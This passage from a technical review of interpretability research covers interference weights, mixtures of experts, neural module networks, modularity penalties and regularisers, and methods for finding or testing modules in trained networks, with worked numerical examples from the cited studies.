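However, these descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. A list of 50 of them would not explain how the weights work together, whereas the account of the string-closing circuit does. A dense model may also have an equally simple organisation that individual weights don't reveal, because it stores features along directions that don't line up with its neurons. The low scores for dense models show that single weights are poor units for explaining these models, not that the models can't be explained.

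### Weights that do nothing or do harm

Superposition also gives dense models connections that serve no purpose. In the earlier example, a layer with two dimensions stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If a later layer reads each feature along its own direction, the strength of the connection from a feature to a reading is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the matching reading and −0.5 for each of the other two. The unneeded −0.5 connections exist because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

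Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. Its vocabulary has 4,096 word pieces, so there are nearly 17 million possible connections from a current piece to a next one. These connections all pass through a channel with only 256 dimensions, so the model can't set each one independently.

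For example, the model correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still gets the word right because its other parts outweigh this connection. A person who read the weights in order of size would start with a connection that nothing in the training data explains.

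Turner and colleagues therefore measured how much each connection changes the model's output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. A connection's size often predicted both poorly. For "IN", ranking connections by effect on the output instead of size moved "utions" far down the list and put sensible capital-letter endings at the top. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, some connections with large effects were harmful, so this ranking doesn't always separate useful connections from harmful ones.

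If interference were the only obstacle, one could remove these connections and read what remained. To try this, the team wrote out every connection between word pieces, positions, features and outputs, which turned the 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, which means the model gave the correct next piece about 1 percent less probability on average. But that left about 99 million connections, more than 30 times the original number of weights, and cutting them to roughly that original number seriously damaged the model. In a random sample, nearly half the connections were helpful on average, so a better way of finding the harmful ones probably wouldn't help much.

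This suggests why Gao and colleagues had to impose sparsity during training. A dense model has learned to rely on very many small connections, and removing the useless ones afterwards doesn't make it sparse. Turner and colleagues suspect it is better to describe the same model in different units. For example, grouping thousands of word pieces by language or part of speech might reduce the connections among them to a few simple rules.

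## Modules built into the architecture

A designer can try to build better units of description into a network by constructing it from separate modules, rather than looking for those units after training. This helps only if each module learns the subproblem intended for it, which depends on the training signal it receives and on which other parts of the network could solve the same subproblem.

### How experts compete for cases

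When one network learns several subtasks, a change to the weights that helps with one can harm the others. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) tried to avoid this with a mixture of experts. All the experts receive the same input, and the router, here called a gate, gives each expert i a share pᵢ of the case, with the shares adding up to 1.

Earlier systems of this kind blended the experts' outputs according to their shares and measured the error of the blend. Suppose the correct answer is 10, expert A outputs 9, expert B outputs 7, and each has a share of one half. The blend is 8, which is too low, so training raises both outputs equally. If the shares stay the same, training stops when A outputs 11 and B outputs 9. The blend is then correct only because the experts have learned to cancel each other's errors, so neither has a role that can be described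 separately.

Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert on its own answer. For a correct answer d and expert outputs oᵢ, the loss is

E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²).

Under this loss, what matters is each expert's share after taking into account how well it did:

rᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½(d − oⱼ)²).

Each training step moves an expert's output in proportion to rᵢ(d − oᵢ). The gate calculates the shares from a score for each expert. Jacobs and Jordan show in a companion paper, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, that this score changes in proportion to rᵢ − pᵢ.

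In the example, A is wrong by 1 and B by 3, so the exponentials are 0.607 and 0.011, and the revised shares are 0.98 and 0.02. For simplicity, suppose training adjusts the outputs and scores directly, with a step size of 1. A's output rises from 9 to 9.98, while B's rises from 7 to 7.05. If both scores start at zero, they become 0.48 and −0.48, which increases A's share from 50 to 72 percent. A will therefore learn even more from the next similar case, and B can become good at other cases. Averaging the two squared errors would have moved B three times as far as A, so B would have started to catch up on a case that A could already handle.

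Jacobs and colleagues tested mixtures of expert networks on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two frequency measurements for each sound. The vowels formed two easily confused pairs. Each expert could divide a plot of the two frequencies with only one straight line. The mixtures classified 90 percent of new examples correctly, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed about half as many passes through the data. Different experts came to specialize in different pairs of vowels.

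In every run with four or eight experts, the network ended up using only two or three, and the rest had shares of practically zero. In one run, two experts separated the same pair of vowels, each drawing part of a slightly curved boundary.

Designers can sometimes predict the division better. Jacobs and Jordan trained a mixture of three experts to report either which of nine objects was in a picture or which of nine places the object was in. The gate received only a label for the task, so it could divide the cases only by task. One expert had no hidden units, a structure that closely matched the task of finding the place, which needs none. The other two had 18 and 36. In every simulation, the simplest expert learned "where" and one of the larger ones learned "what".

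### Modules when the right division is known

Researchers can't easily tell whether modules have divided a real task correctly, because nobody has a list of its subproblems. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) therefore trained about 20,000 networks on artificial tasks with between 2 and 32 known rules. In the simplest version, each example consisted of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that identified a rule. The correct answer was αc·x₁ + βc·x₂, where each rule had its own αc and βc. Other versions used sequences and suited networks with attention or recurrent layers.

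They compared four designs. The modular ones had exactly one module for each rule.

| Design | What determines each module's share |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | There is only one network |
| Modular | A learned score based on the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular, restricted gate | A learned score based on the rule label only |
| Ground truth | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

One way this can fail is collapse, where some modules go unused and others have to handle several rules. For R equally common rules, Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case as

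1 − R × (average share of the least used module).

With four modules, this measure of collapse is 0 if each has an average share of 25 percent, 0.6 if the least used has 10 percent, and 1 if one is never used. But modules can avoid collapse without specialising, for example if all four contribute equally to every rule. Another measure is therefore based on how much information the choice of module gives about the rule. It is 0 if each module handles a different rule and 1 if the choice of module gives no information. With two rules and two modules, if each module handles 90 percent of one rule and 10 percent of the other, the score is 0.47, about halfway between these extremes, even though the division looks fairly clean.

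The ground-truth design performed best in most of the comparisons, and specialisation helped most when there were many rules. Ordinary modular networks usually beat monolithic ones, though often only slightly, and monolithic networks sometimes did better when there were few rules. The trained modules were far from specialising in one rule each. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, and giving the gate only the rule label as input helped only slightly.

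This is strong evidence against assuming that training will put the expected subproblem in each part. The modular networks could represent the right division, and it would have improved their performance, but training didn't find it. One reason may be that every module received the rule label as an input, so a single module could learn several rules. However, Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each design, and they suggest that further measures, such as a penalty for uneven use of the modules, might help.

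### Modules with names

Neural module networks go further than a mixture of experts by giving each module a name and an intended job. For each question, the system assembles a network from these modules. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, it might build

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

The `find` module should mark all the dogs, and the `filter` module should keep the black ones. The network then counts both groups and compares the totals. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so these steps may not explain how the network reaches it.

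Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules performed the functions they were named for. In one task, the network decided whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. The researchers gave it the correct arrangement of modules for each sentence, so a wrong arrangement could not explain a bad result. For 536 examples, they compared each module's output with boxes that people had drawn around the objects it should have selected.

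They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that the module selected. If there are four dogs and `find` selects five boxes, three of them dogs, these shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. The highest possible average in this test was 0.89, because the software that proposed boxes missed some objects.

| Version | Correct answers | Match with module names (F1) |
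|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting with a small learned correction | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small correction, restricted word inputs | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small correction, supervised modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small correction, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had the least meaningful modules. Its `count` module had access to the picture's visual features, so it could do the work of `find` and `filter` itself. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, yet `count` still produced the correct answer, three. Someone relying on the module names would have been wrong about which part of the network detected the dogs.

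A counting module that adds up probabilities has nothing to learn, so the earlier modules have to produce useful outputs. But it can count an object twice if two boxes overlap, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5 percent each as one object. The small learned correction addresses both problems using fewer than 300 weights and no visual features.

Restricting the word inputs prevents a less obvious leak of information. A language model's representation of a word depends on the surrounding words, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already contain information about "red". The `find` module can then look for red cars, which makes `filter` redundant. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by removing the other words before computing the module's input. They also trained `find` and `filter` on a separate set of pictures with labelled objects, which gave these modules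 direct feedback on their outputs.

Both changes together raised the match to 0.47, while accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the flexible counter. On a task with questions about written passages, direct feedback reduced the modules' average error from 11.2 to 6.5, while the score for correct answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing a module that could answer a question from the passage without using the others also made the remaining modules' behavior match their names more closely, but it lowered the score for answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

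Even in the best image version, the module names were much more reliable for some inputs than for others. The average match was 0.71 for finding dogs, a common object in the data, but only 0.05 for finding safety pins. Someone debugging an error about safety pins would therefore have had little reason to trust `find`, although its overall score might have led them to trust it.

Faithful modules didn't always help networks with new kinds of problem. In the image task, the least faithful network tended to do best on three tests with unfamiliar combinations of modules. But direct feedback on the modules did help with written passages. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on questions about minimums and "less than", and the feedback raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

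### Penalising connections between modules

Rather than giving modules names, a designer can encourage them to form by penalising the connections between them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the units on each side of a grid of weights into groups and calculated

C = Σ (squared weights within groups) / Σ (all squared weights).

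Training then minimised the ordinary loss minus λC, so a larger λ put more pressure on the network to keep its connections within groups. In the earlier normalised-cut example, eight weights of 4 lie within groups and eight weights of 1 lie between them, so C is 128/136, or about 0.94.

Ordinary training left the groups highly connected. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, even the best division into two groups that the team found had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Fine-tuning the language model Pythia-70m with the new loss raised C for four groups from 0.24 to 0.97 in two passes through the data. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly even when the loss had separated its groups completely, and it seemed to use the same Fourier method as an ordinary transformer.

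However, the groups were no more specialised than those in ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but ordinary networks also had groups that specialised in particular classes. In the language model Gemma, after it was trained on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialised by topic with or without the loss, and the version with separated groups performed worse.

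This isn't very surprising, because the loss favours separation without specifying what to separate. Training could satisfy the penalty by forming separate groups that each mix several computations. Golechha and colleagues also chose the groups arbitrarily, as equal blocks of neighbouring units, and suggest that these may have been the wrong size for the subtasks they tested.

Separation made some circuits smaller. When the researchers pruned CIFAR-10 networks to find the weights needed for each class, the circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 percent more weights than those in the separated network. The loss applied to only a tiny share of the network's weights, so removing those connections can't explain the whole difference. Smaller circuits may be less work to study, but the comparison covers only one small network design, and pruning can produce circuits that the original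 network doesn't use.

### Noise that separates channels

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, produced modules that did match the task, without specifying them in advance. They took the idea from nerve cells, whose activity tends to vary more when they are more active. During training, they added noise to each unit with a variance of

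σ²|h|^α,

where h is the unit's activity. With α = 0, every unit gets the same amount of noise. With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process, and with α = 2 it grows with the square.

The network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output depended on only one input, through a randomly generated curve. Networks trained without noise, or with the same noise everywhere, mixed the inputs in their hidden layers and separated them later. With α = 1 or 2, the network developed a separate channel for each input.

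The type of noise affects how much error a noisy unit causes in the next layer. A unit with activity h and outgoing weight w adds w²σ²|h|^α to the expected squared error. With σ = 0.1, a weight of 2 and an activity of 4, this is 0.04 for α = 0, 0.16 for α = 1 and 0.64 for α = 2. When α is 0, the error doesn't depend on activity, and the noise acts like the ordinary squared penalty on weights, which doesn't discourage units from mixing inputs. For example, if two units each pass on one input with a weight of 1, their squared weights add up to 2. The total is still 2 if each unit mixes both inputs, with weights of about 0.71 and 0.71 in one and 0.71 and −0.71 in the other.

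When α is 1 or 2, the cost depends on both weights and activity, which favours separate channels in a network with a ReLU-like activation function. Penalising w²h² directly had the same effect without noise. In linear networks, noise with α = 2 didn't produce channels, and the penalty worked less well with activation functions that level off. Dropout produced channels, because switching off a unit with probability p creates noise with an average square of ph². Weight decay didn't produce them, although it might seem a natural substitute for Clune and colleagues' connection cost.

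The channels also matched the structure of more complicated tasks. When the task required mixing two of the inputs before applying the curves, the network mixed them in the first layer and kept four channels afterwards. When the mixing came at the end, the network kept the channels separate until the last layer.

However, discovering the channels takes a lot of data. To learn that each output doesn't change when the other inputs do, the network needs examples close together in every direction. In the experiments, the amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs, another case of the curse of dimensionality. A network built with the right division could treat each input as a separate problem and might avoid this growth. Too much noise also made the network less accurate.

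Qian and colleagues did find a large benefit when data covered only part of a task, but in networks whose modules they had built in by hand. The task was to learn

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

from examples where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign. One network processed the two inputs in separate modules before combining them, and two others let the inputs mix from the start. On new examples with opposite signs, the modular network was usually about as accurate as on its training data, while the others did much worse. Its modules computed x₁² and x₂², apart from scaling and a constant, as the designers intended.

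In two or three of 20 runs, though, the modular network learned a different solution. In its simplest version, each module outputs x² for positive inputs and −x² for negative ones, and the final part ignores the sign of the total. This gives the correct answer whenever both inputs have the same sign. But if x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is −0.5, the two results cancel and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37. A module can therefore compute the wrong function even when the network has the right wiring and fits the training data perfectly.

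The depth of the modules also affected how much of the calculation they did. In a test with four inputs, single-layer modules left part of the calculation to the fully connected layers that followed. Modules with two or more layers mostly did the whole calculation, apart from scaling, although the later layers could have done some of it.

### Experts in language models

Many large language models use mixtures of experts, but mainly to have more weights without using all of them for every word. In their April 2026 survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues note that training typically encourages the router to spread work evenly among experts, not to divide it in a way people can understand. This guards against the router relying on only a few experts, but it doesn't require them to specialise. If every expert handled an equal share of French,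 chemistry and Python, the load would be perfectly balanced, but the choice of expert would reveal nothing about the subject.

The survey does, however, cite two 2025 analyses showing that the router's choices follow distinct patterns in different layers and that researchers can steer them to change a model's behaviour in predictable ways. This is evidence that the choice of expert matters, but it doesn't show that each expert performs a single function, since an expert that the router selects for French text may still do several unrelated things with it.

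Some researchers have redesigned the experts to make them easier to understand. MoE-X, a 2025 design, uses ReLU inside the experts so that fewer units are active at once. MONET and MxD can divide the work among hundreds of thousands of very small experts, in the hope that each will handle a single feature. People would need automated methods to describe that many experts, and the router may leave many underused.

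Other designs give the router information about the task. Apollo-MoE, for example, organises its experts by language family. With gradient routing, which Golechha and colleagues describe as a related method, researchers decide in advance which part of a network will learn each task. This gives them better grounds for labelling a part, and one intended use is to remove an ability by disabling the part meant to learn it. But researchers still have to test whether other parts have learned the same ability.

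### Other designs and their costs

Gao, Meng and colleagues group designs for interpretable language models into five families. Each makes something different easier to read.

| Family | Example | What people can inspect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent functions | Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | A curve for each connection | Slow and unstable training, and often worse performance at larger sizes |
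| Named concepts | Concept bottleneck models | The concepts that determine the answer | Loss of information that the list of concepts leaves out |
| Separate representations | Backpack language models | Several fixed vectors for the senses of each word | Difficulty with meanings that don't simply add up |
| Separate modules | Mixtures of experts | Which experts the router chooses | Difficult routing and underused experts |
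| Sparsity | Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits | Inefficient use of current hardware |

Concept bottleneck models come closest to having components whose names reliably describe what they compute. A model that identifies birds might first predict wing colour and beak shape, then use only those predictions to determine the species. People label the concepts in the training data, so the model gets direct feedback on each one. If the list leaves out something important, such as tail length, accuracy falls. Some versions therefore add a side channel for other information, but the model may then rely on that channel instead of the named concepts. Subramanian and colleagues had a similar problem with the module that answered questions directly from a passage.

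According to the survey, researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, and they usually measure interpretability with proxies such as sparsity or modularity, which don't reliably indicate whether people understand a model.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, June 2026) traces the opacity of neural networks to hardware. It argues that graphics chips encourage dense designs because they make it easy to move large amounts of data between all parts of a network. If communication were slower and more limited, designers would have to make each part do more by itself and send less to the others.

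Seet and colleagues reason by analogy with simpler models. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, so readers can see what each input contributes. The model becomes harder to follow when it also needs terms for combinations of inputs. With 20 inputs, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Seet and colleagues would allow such terms but penalise them during training, so that a model uses one only when it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

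None of the hardware the authors consider is ready to replace graphics chips for this purpose. Existing analogue electronics can run networks efficiently, but they are often less efficient for training and give designers little reason to make networks more localised. Molecular machines might combine expressive parts with low energy use, but nobody can build them yet. The authors expect that companies wouldn't switch for interpretability alone and suggest that governments could encourage them by taxing data centres that use a lot of energy.

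Seet and colleagues report no experiments, and their main example of localised hardware is the brain, which people find very hard to interpret. They attribute this to the unfamiliar functions that nerve cells compute, not to the brain's local organisation. They may be right, but then localisation alone isn't enough to make a system interpretable. Golechha and colleagues separated their groups thoroughly, and this didn't make the groups' purpose any clearer either.

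### When a module's name can be trusted

A module's name reliably describes its role for a given kind of input if the module's output matches the name on those inputs and the rest of the network uses that output as the name implies. Direct feedback on the module makes its output more likely to match. Limiting the information later parts receive, or what they can compute, makes them more likely to use the output as implied, because they can't easily do the module's job themselves.

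People can test the conditions separately. To test `find[dogs]`, they could compare its output with hand-drawn boxes, including on pictures of unusual dogs. They could then delete one box from the module's output for a picture of three dogs and check whether the count falls to two. If the count stays at three, the network is getting its information some other way, and correcting `find` may not correct the answer.

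An expert in a mixture-of-experts language model usually has no label that says what it does. Researchers have to study the trained network and propose a description before they can test it, just as they would for a module that nobody designed.

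## Modules found in ordinary trained networks

Researchers have to study a trained network to learn what its experts do, so they could also look for modules in an ordinary network. If the argument from a modular world is right, they will find some. They would then need to find out whether each module is confined to particular neurons, attention heads or layers, or is spread across them.

### Clusters in the weights

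Designers configure each layer separately, but *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out that layers are not modules in the network science sense. A module must have strong connections between its own units, and the units in a layer connect only to other layers. The researchers therefore looked for clusters that run across layers. They trained ten fully connected networks for each setting below, removed 90 percent of the weights and calculated the n-cut for four groups.

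| Images | No dropout | Shuffled weights | Dropout | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.00 | 2.04 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Clothing | 1.88 | 1.99 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

An n-cut divided by four is the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group. In the clothing networks with dropout, this share was about 43 percent, compared with 50 percent after shuffling. The clusters are real but far from separate, and the researchers call the networks "rather monolithic". Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all their shuffled versions.

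Dropout increased clustering, although the researchers had reason to expect a decrease, since a unit that may lose some of its inputs should draw on many of them. The increase fits the later finding by Qian and colleagues that dropout separates channels.

In their 2021 study, Filan and colleagues extended the measurements to six large image networks trained on ImageNet. Each was more clustered than almost all of its shuffled versions. Inception-V3 also had a low n-cut in absolute terms, which the team attributes to its modular architecture. A low n-cut can therefore result from the designers' choice of wiring as well as from training. Smaller convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were typically no more clustered than their shuffled versions, unless the team used both dropout and pruning.

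One experiment used images of two digits side by side to test whether clusters come from parts of a network working independently. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits could differ and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Processing the two halves separately should help more with addition than with naming. Relative to their shuffled versions, networks trained to add were more clustered than networks trained to name digits, but their n-cuts were no lower. This is modest evidence that the task affects the clusters, and it doesn't show that any cluster handles one half of the image.

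### The same job learned twice

Researchers can also choose a function first and then train a mask to find the weights that perform it. Csordás and colleagues used such masks to test for two properties of a good modular design: using different weights for different functions, and reusing the same weights whenever the same function is needed. They found some specialisation but little reuse.

In the network that learned to add and to multiply, the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the middle layers. The team also kept only the weights for one operation and gave the network inputs that called for the other. A feedforward network tended to carry out the operation it still had, while a recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers. This suggests that the two operations were more intertwined in the recurrent network.

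In the double-addition experiment, a recurrent network learned addition twice in separate weights. A network can't use the same units for two sums it must do at the same time, so the team then gave a feedforward network only one pair of numbers at a time, which made sharing possible. When they removed the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell to 20 percent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94 percent. A recurrent network that received the pairs one after the other also learned addition twice. Which weights two tasks shared depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the tasks were.

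Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty reusing a function because the same weights have to move information and transform it. To use one adder for two different pairs of numbers, a network must bring both pairs to the same place in the same format, which it rarely learns to do.

When a network duplicates a function, correcting one copy may leave a faulty copy elsewhere. The team found a related problem in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained a network on all kinds of command, then trained a mask on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump action, and the remaining network did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The original network had evidently learned some weights that served only particular combinations, even though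 one rule covers them all.

Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 shared many features across classes but also had weights that served a single class. Researchers found these weights by training a mask on nine of the ten classes. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, with little effect on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

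### Tasks whose parts are known

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, looked for modules in networks trained on tasks whose correct division they knew. One task had four binary inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. To see whether a trained network kept these halves separate, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path from an input to an output, then added up the products.

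Nine networks were trained, each with one to three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 units. All nine solved the task perfectly, but the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than the other paths only in the three networks with one hidden layer. Repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining made this separation appear in the deeper networks too.

A second task required an intermediate result that many outputs could reuse. Three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second were enough to learn the task, but wider networks used nearly all their units for it. Removing connections alone didn't reliably recover the group of three, so the team had to remove whole units first and then connections.

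However, the path measure ignores the signs of the weights, so it can miss a division that exists. Suppose a network without activation functions copies two inputs to two outputs. Its first hidden unit holds 0.71 times the sum of the inputs, and its second holds 0.71 times their difference. Two paths connect the second input to the first output, with strengths of 0.5 and −0.5, so they cancel. The measure adds them up as 1, the same total it gives for the first input, which does affect that output. The two computations are fully separate, but along directions in the hidden layer that don't match individual units.

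### Three levels at which modules can exist

Saha and colleagues built their method to find divisions of this kind. They convert a layer's activity h into new coordinates z = Qh, then divide z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. The constraints they place on the matrix Q determine the level at which they look for divisions.

- **Neurons.** Q may only change the order of the units, so each block is a set of neurons.
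- **Rotated axes.** Q may rotate the activity, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- **General linear maps.** Q may be any reversible linear map, with a limit on how unequally it stretches different directions.

Each level includes the one before it. For example, suppose a layer with two units stores a motion signal m and a colour signal c. If one unit holds m and the other holds c, each module is a single neuron. If the units hold 0.71(m + c) and 0.71(m − c), no neuron is specialised, but a rotation recovers both signals. If they hold m + c and c, the directions for motion and colour are only 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put them on separate axes, but a general linear map can, because subtracting the second unit from the first leaves m.

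The team learns Q while keeping the network's own weights frozen. Gradient descent adjusts Q together with two linear readouts, one trained to produce the right answers for task A from the first block alone, and the other to do the same for task B from the second. Gradient descent can't search directly through reorderings of the neurons, because a neuron is either in a block or not. The team therefore uses it to adjust a table of fractional assignments, in which every row and column adds up to 1, and rounds the result to the nearest real reordering. For rotations, a formula turns any set of numbers into a valid rotation. For general maps, the team combines two rotations with a separate stretch along each axis, and starts the search from the best rotation it has found.

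A successful readout shows only that a block contains enough information for its task. To test whether the network depends on a block, the team disables it at every time step. They score the result with the double-dissociation index described earlier, which in symbols is

DDI = max(0, min(T₁, T₂) − max(S₁, S₂)),

where T₁ and T₂ are the intended drops in accuracy and S₁ and S₂ are the side effects.

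### One component changed, same tasks

Saha and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks with 256 units that had learned 11 simple tasks from neuroscience. They compared two of these tasks, which have no steps in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger.

Some networks used the softplus activation function, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. Others used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To find specialised units, the team compared how much each unit's activity varied in the two tasks:

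(variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B).

A unit with a variance of 3 in one task and 1 in the other scores 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which task has the higher variance. The team counted units scoring above 0.5 or below −0.5 as specialised.

| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised units | 74% | 30% |
| Index for neurons, grouped by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
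| Index for rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Index for general linear maps | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A linear map splits the tanh network's activity into two parts that the tasks use largely separately. Someone who disabled only neurons would miss this and conclude that the softplus network has modules but the tanh network doesn't. Even searching for a better grouping of neurons raises the tanh network's index only to 0.08.

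This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of one component, the activation function. Both kinds of network had the same number of units, trained on the same 11 tasks, and were more than 95 percent accurate on each. Both contained modules, but the activation function determined whether those modules lined up with neurons.

The shapes of the two functions may explain this. A softplus unit with a strongly negative input outputs nearly zero and hardly responds to small changes, so training can switch it off for one task. A tanh unit is most responsive when its output is zero. When it stops responding, its output is near −1 or 1 and still affects other units. Tanh therefore makes it harder for a network to reserve a unit for one task. Qian and colleagues similarly found that their penalty for mixing signals worked less well with activation functions that level off.

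The index is lower for tanh even with the most flexible map, so the activation function may also affect how cleanly the tasks separate. For softplus, general maps scored slightly below rotations. Every rotation is a general map, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best division. Saha and colleagues report the spread across trained copies for other networks, but not for these.

Whether modules existed depended on the tasks. The team also paired the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with a version that added a delay, and with one in which the network had to ignore a second set of stimuli. The tasks in each pair share their main computation. Even with the most favourable settings for a general linear map, the index was at most 0.05 with either activation function.

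The ten tanh networks that reported either motion or colour had modules only at the third level. Neurons and rotations gave an index near zero for every block size the team tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions. With a general linear map, the team obtained these accuracies, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| Disabled part | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
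| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The remainder matters to both tasks, so these networks have two specialised parts and a shared one rather than two independent halves. Nobody has yet worked out what the shared part does.

### Image and language models

The team also looked for separate subspaces for an image's content and its artistic style in pretrained image networks. Using 100 scenes, each in 100 styles, they found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio below is the number of same-style neighbours in the style subspace divided by the number in the content subspace. The content ratio is the same calculation for neighbours showing the same scene, with the subspaces swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

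| Network, with a general linear map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 16.1 | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the team could only regroup Swin-Base's neurons, both ratios were close to 1. As in the tanh networks, the division exists but doesn't follow individual neurons. ResNets were the main exception, since even a general linear map barely separated style from content. Convolution can't explain this, because VGG and ConvNeXt use it too. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, don't explain it by themselves, because ConvNeXt and Swin also have them.

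The team used a similar method to separate grammatical structure from meaning in three language models. The researchers acknowledge that some of the apparent success with meaning may arise because paraphrases often repeat words from the original. They didn't disable the subspaces in the image or language models, so the results show that the information can be separated, but not that the models use it separately.

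The method requires an investigator to name two functions and provide examples of each, so it can find only modules that someone already suspects.

### A contract for taking a network apart

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask when a classifier can be replaced by separate components without changing its behaviour. They build one component per class by freezing the original network's weights and learning a mask over its neurons or channels. Each component scores its own class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

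They focus on inputs about which the classifier is nearly undecided, because a decomposition can agree with the original on easy cases and still differ on hard ones. An input's margin is the gap between the scores of the two leading classes. If the scores are 5.1 for "company", 4.9 for "school" and 1.0 for "animal", the margin is 0.2. The test uses the fifth of inputs with the smallest margins. A valid decomposition must meet three conditions:

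1. The components together disagree with the original network on at most 10 percent of these inputs.
2. For any two components, the units they share make up at most half of the units that either uses.
3. Every component leaves out at least 30 percent of the units.

The second condition rules out a trivial solution in which all the components are nearly the same network. For example, one standard pruning method had a disagreement of only 0.010, but its components had an overlap of 0.994. Another method failed both conditions, with a disagreement of 0.35 and an overlap of 0.87.

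Lee and colleagues tested their method on a small version of BERT, a language transformer, and on two image networks, a convolutional ResNet and a transformer called DeiT, but only one setting met the contract.

| Network and task | Disagreement (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia (14 classes of text) | 0.052 | 0.36 | Met |
| BERT, AG News (4 classes of news) | 0.21 | 0.40 | Not met |
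| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Above limit | Within limit | Not met |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | Above limit | Within limit | Not met |

Even on DBPedia, disagreement for individual components ranged from 0.017 to 0.51. The complete system did better because the other components could make up for a poor one, so anyone relying on a single component would have to check it separately.

Lee and colleagues conclude that architecture determines whether a network can be decomposed. In their view, BERT keeps information about each class in a few separate places, while image networks spread it over shared features. But they tested BERT only on text and the other networks only on images, so architecture and task vary together. BERT also passed on one text task and failed on another, so architecture alone doesn't determine the result. DeiT, which is also a transformer, failed. The researchers note that their two text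 tasks differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the number of classes, and that only a controlled study could isolate the cause. The same caution applies to their comparison of architectures. A fairer test would train a convolutional network and a transformer on both text tasks and match them for accuracy.

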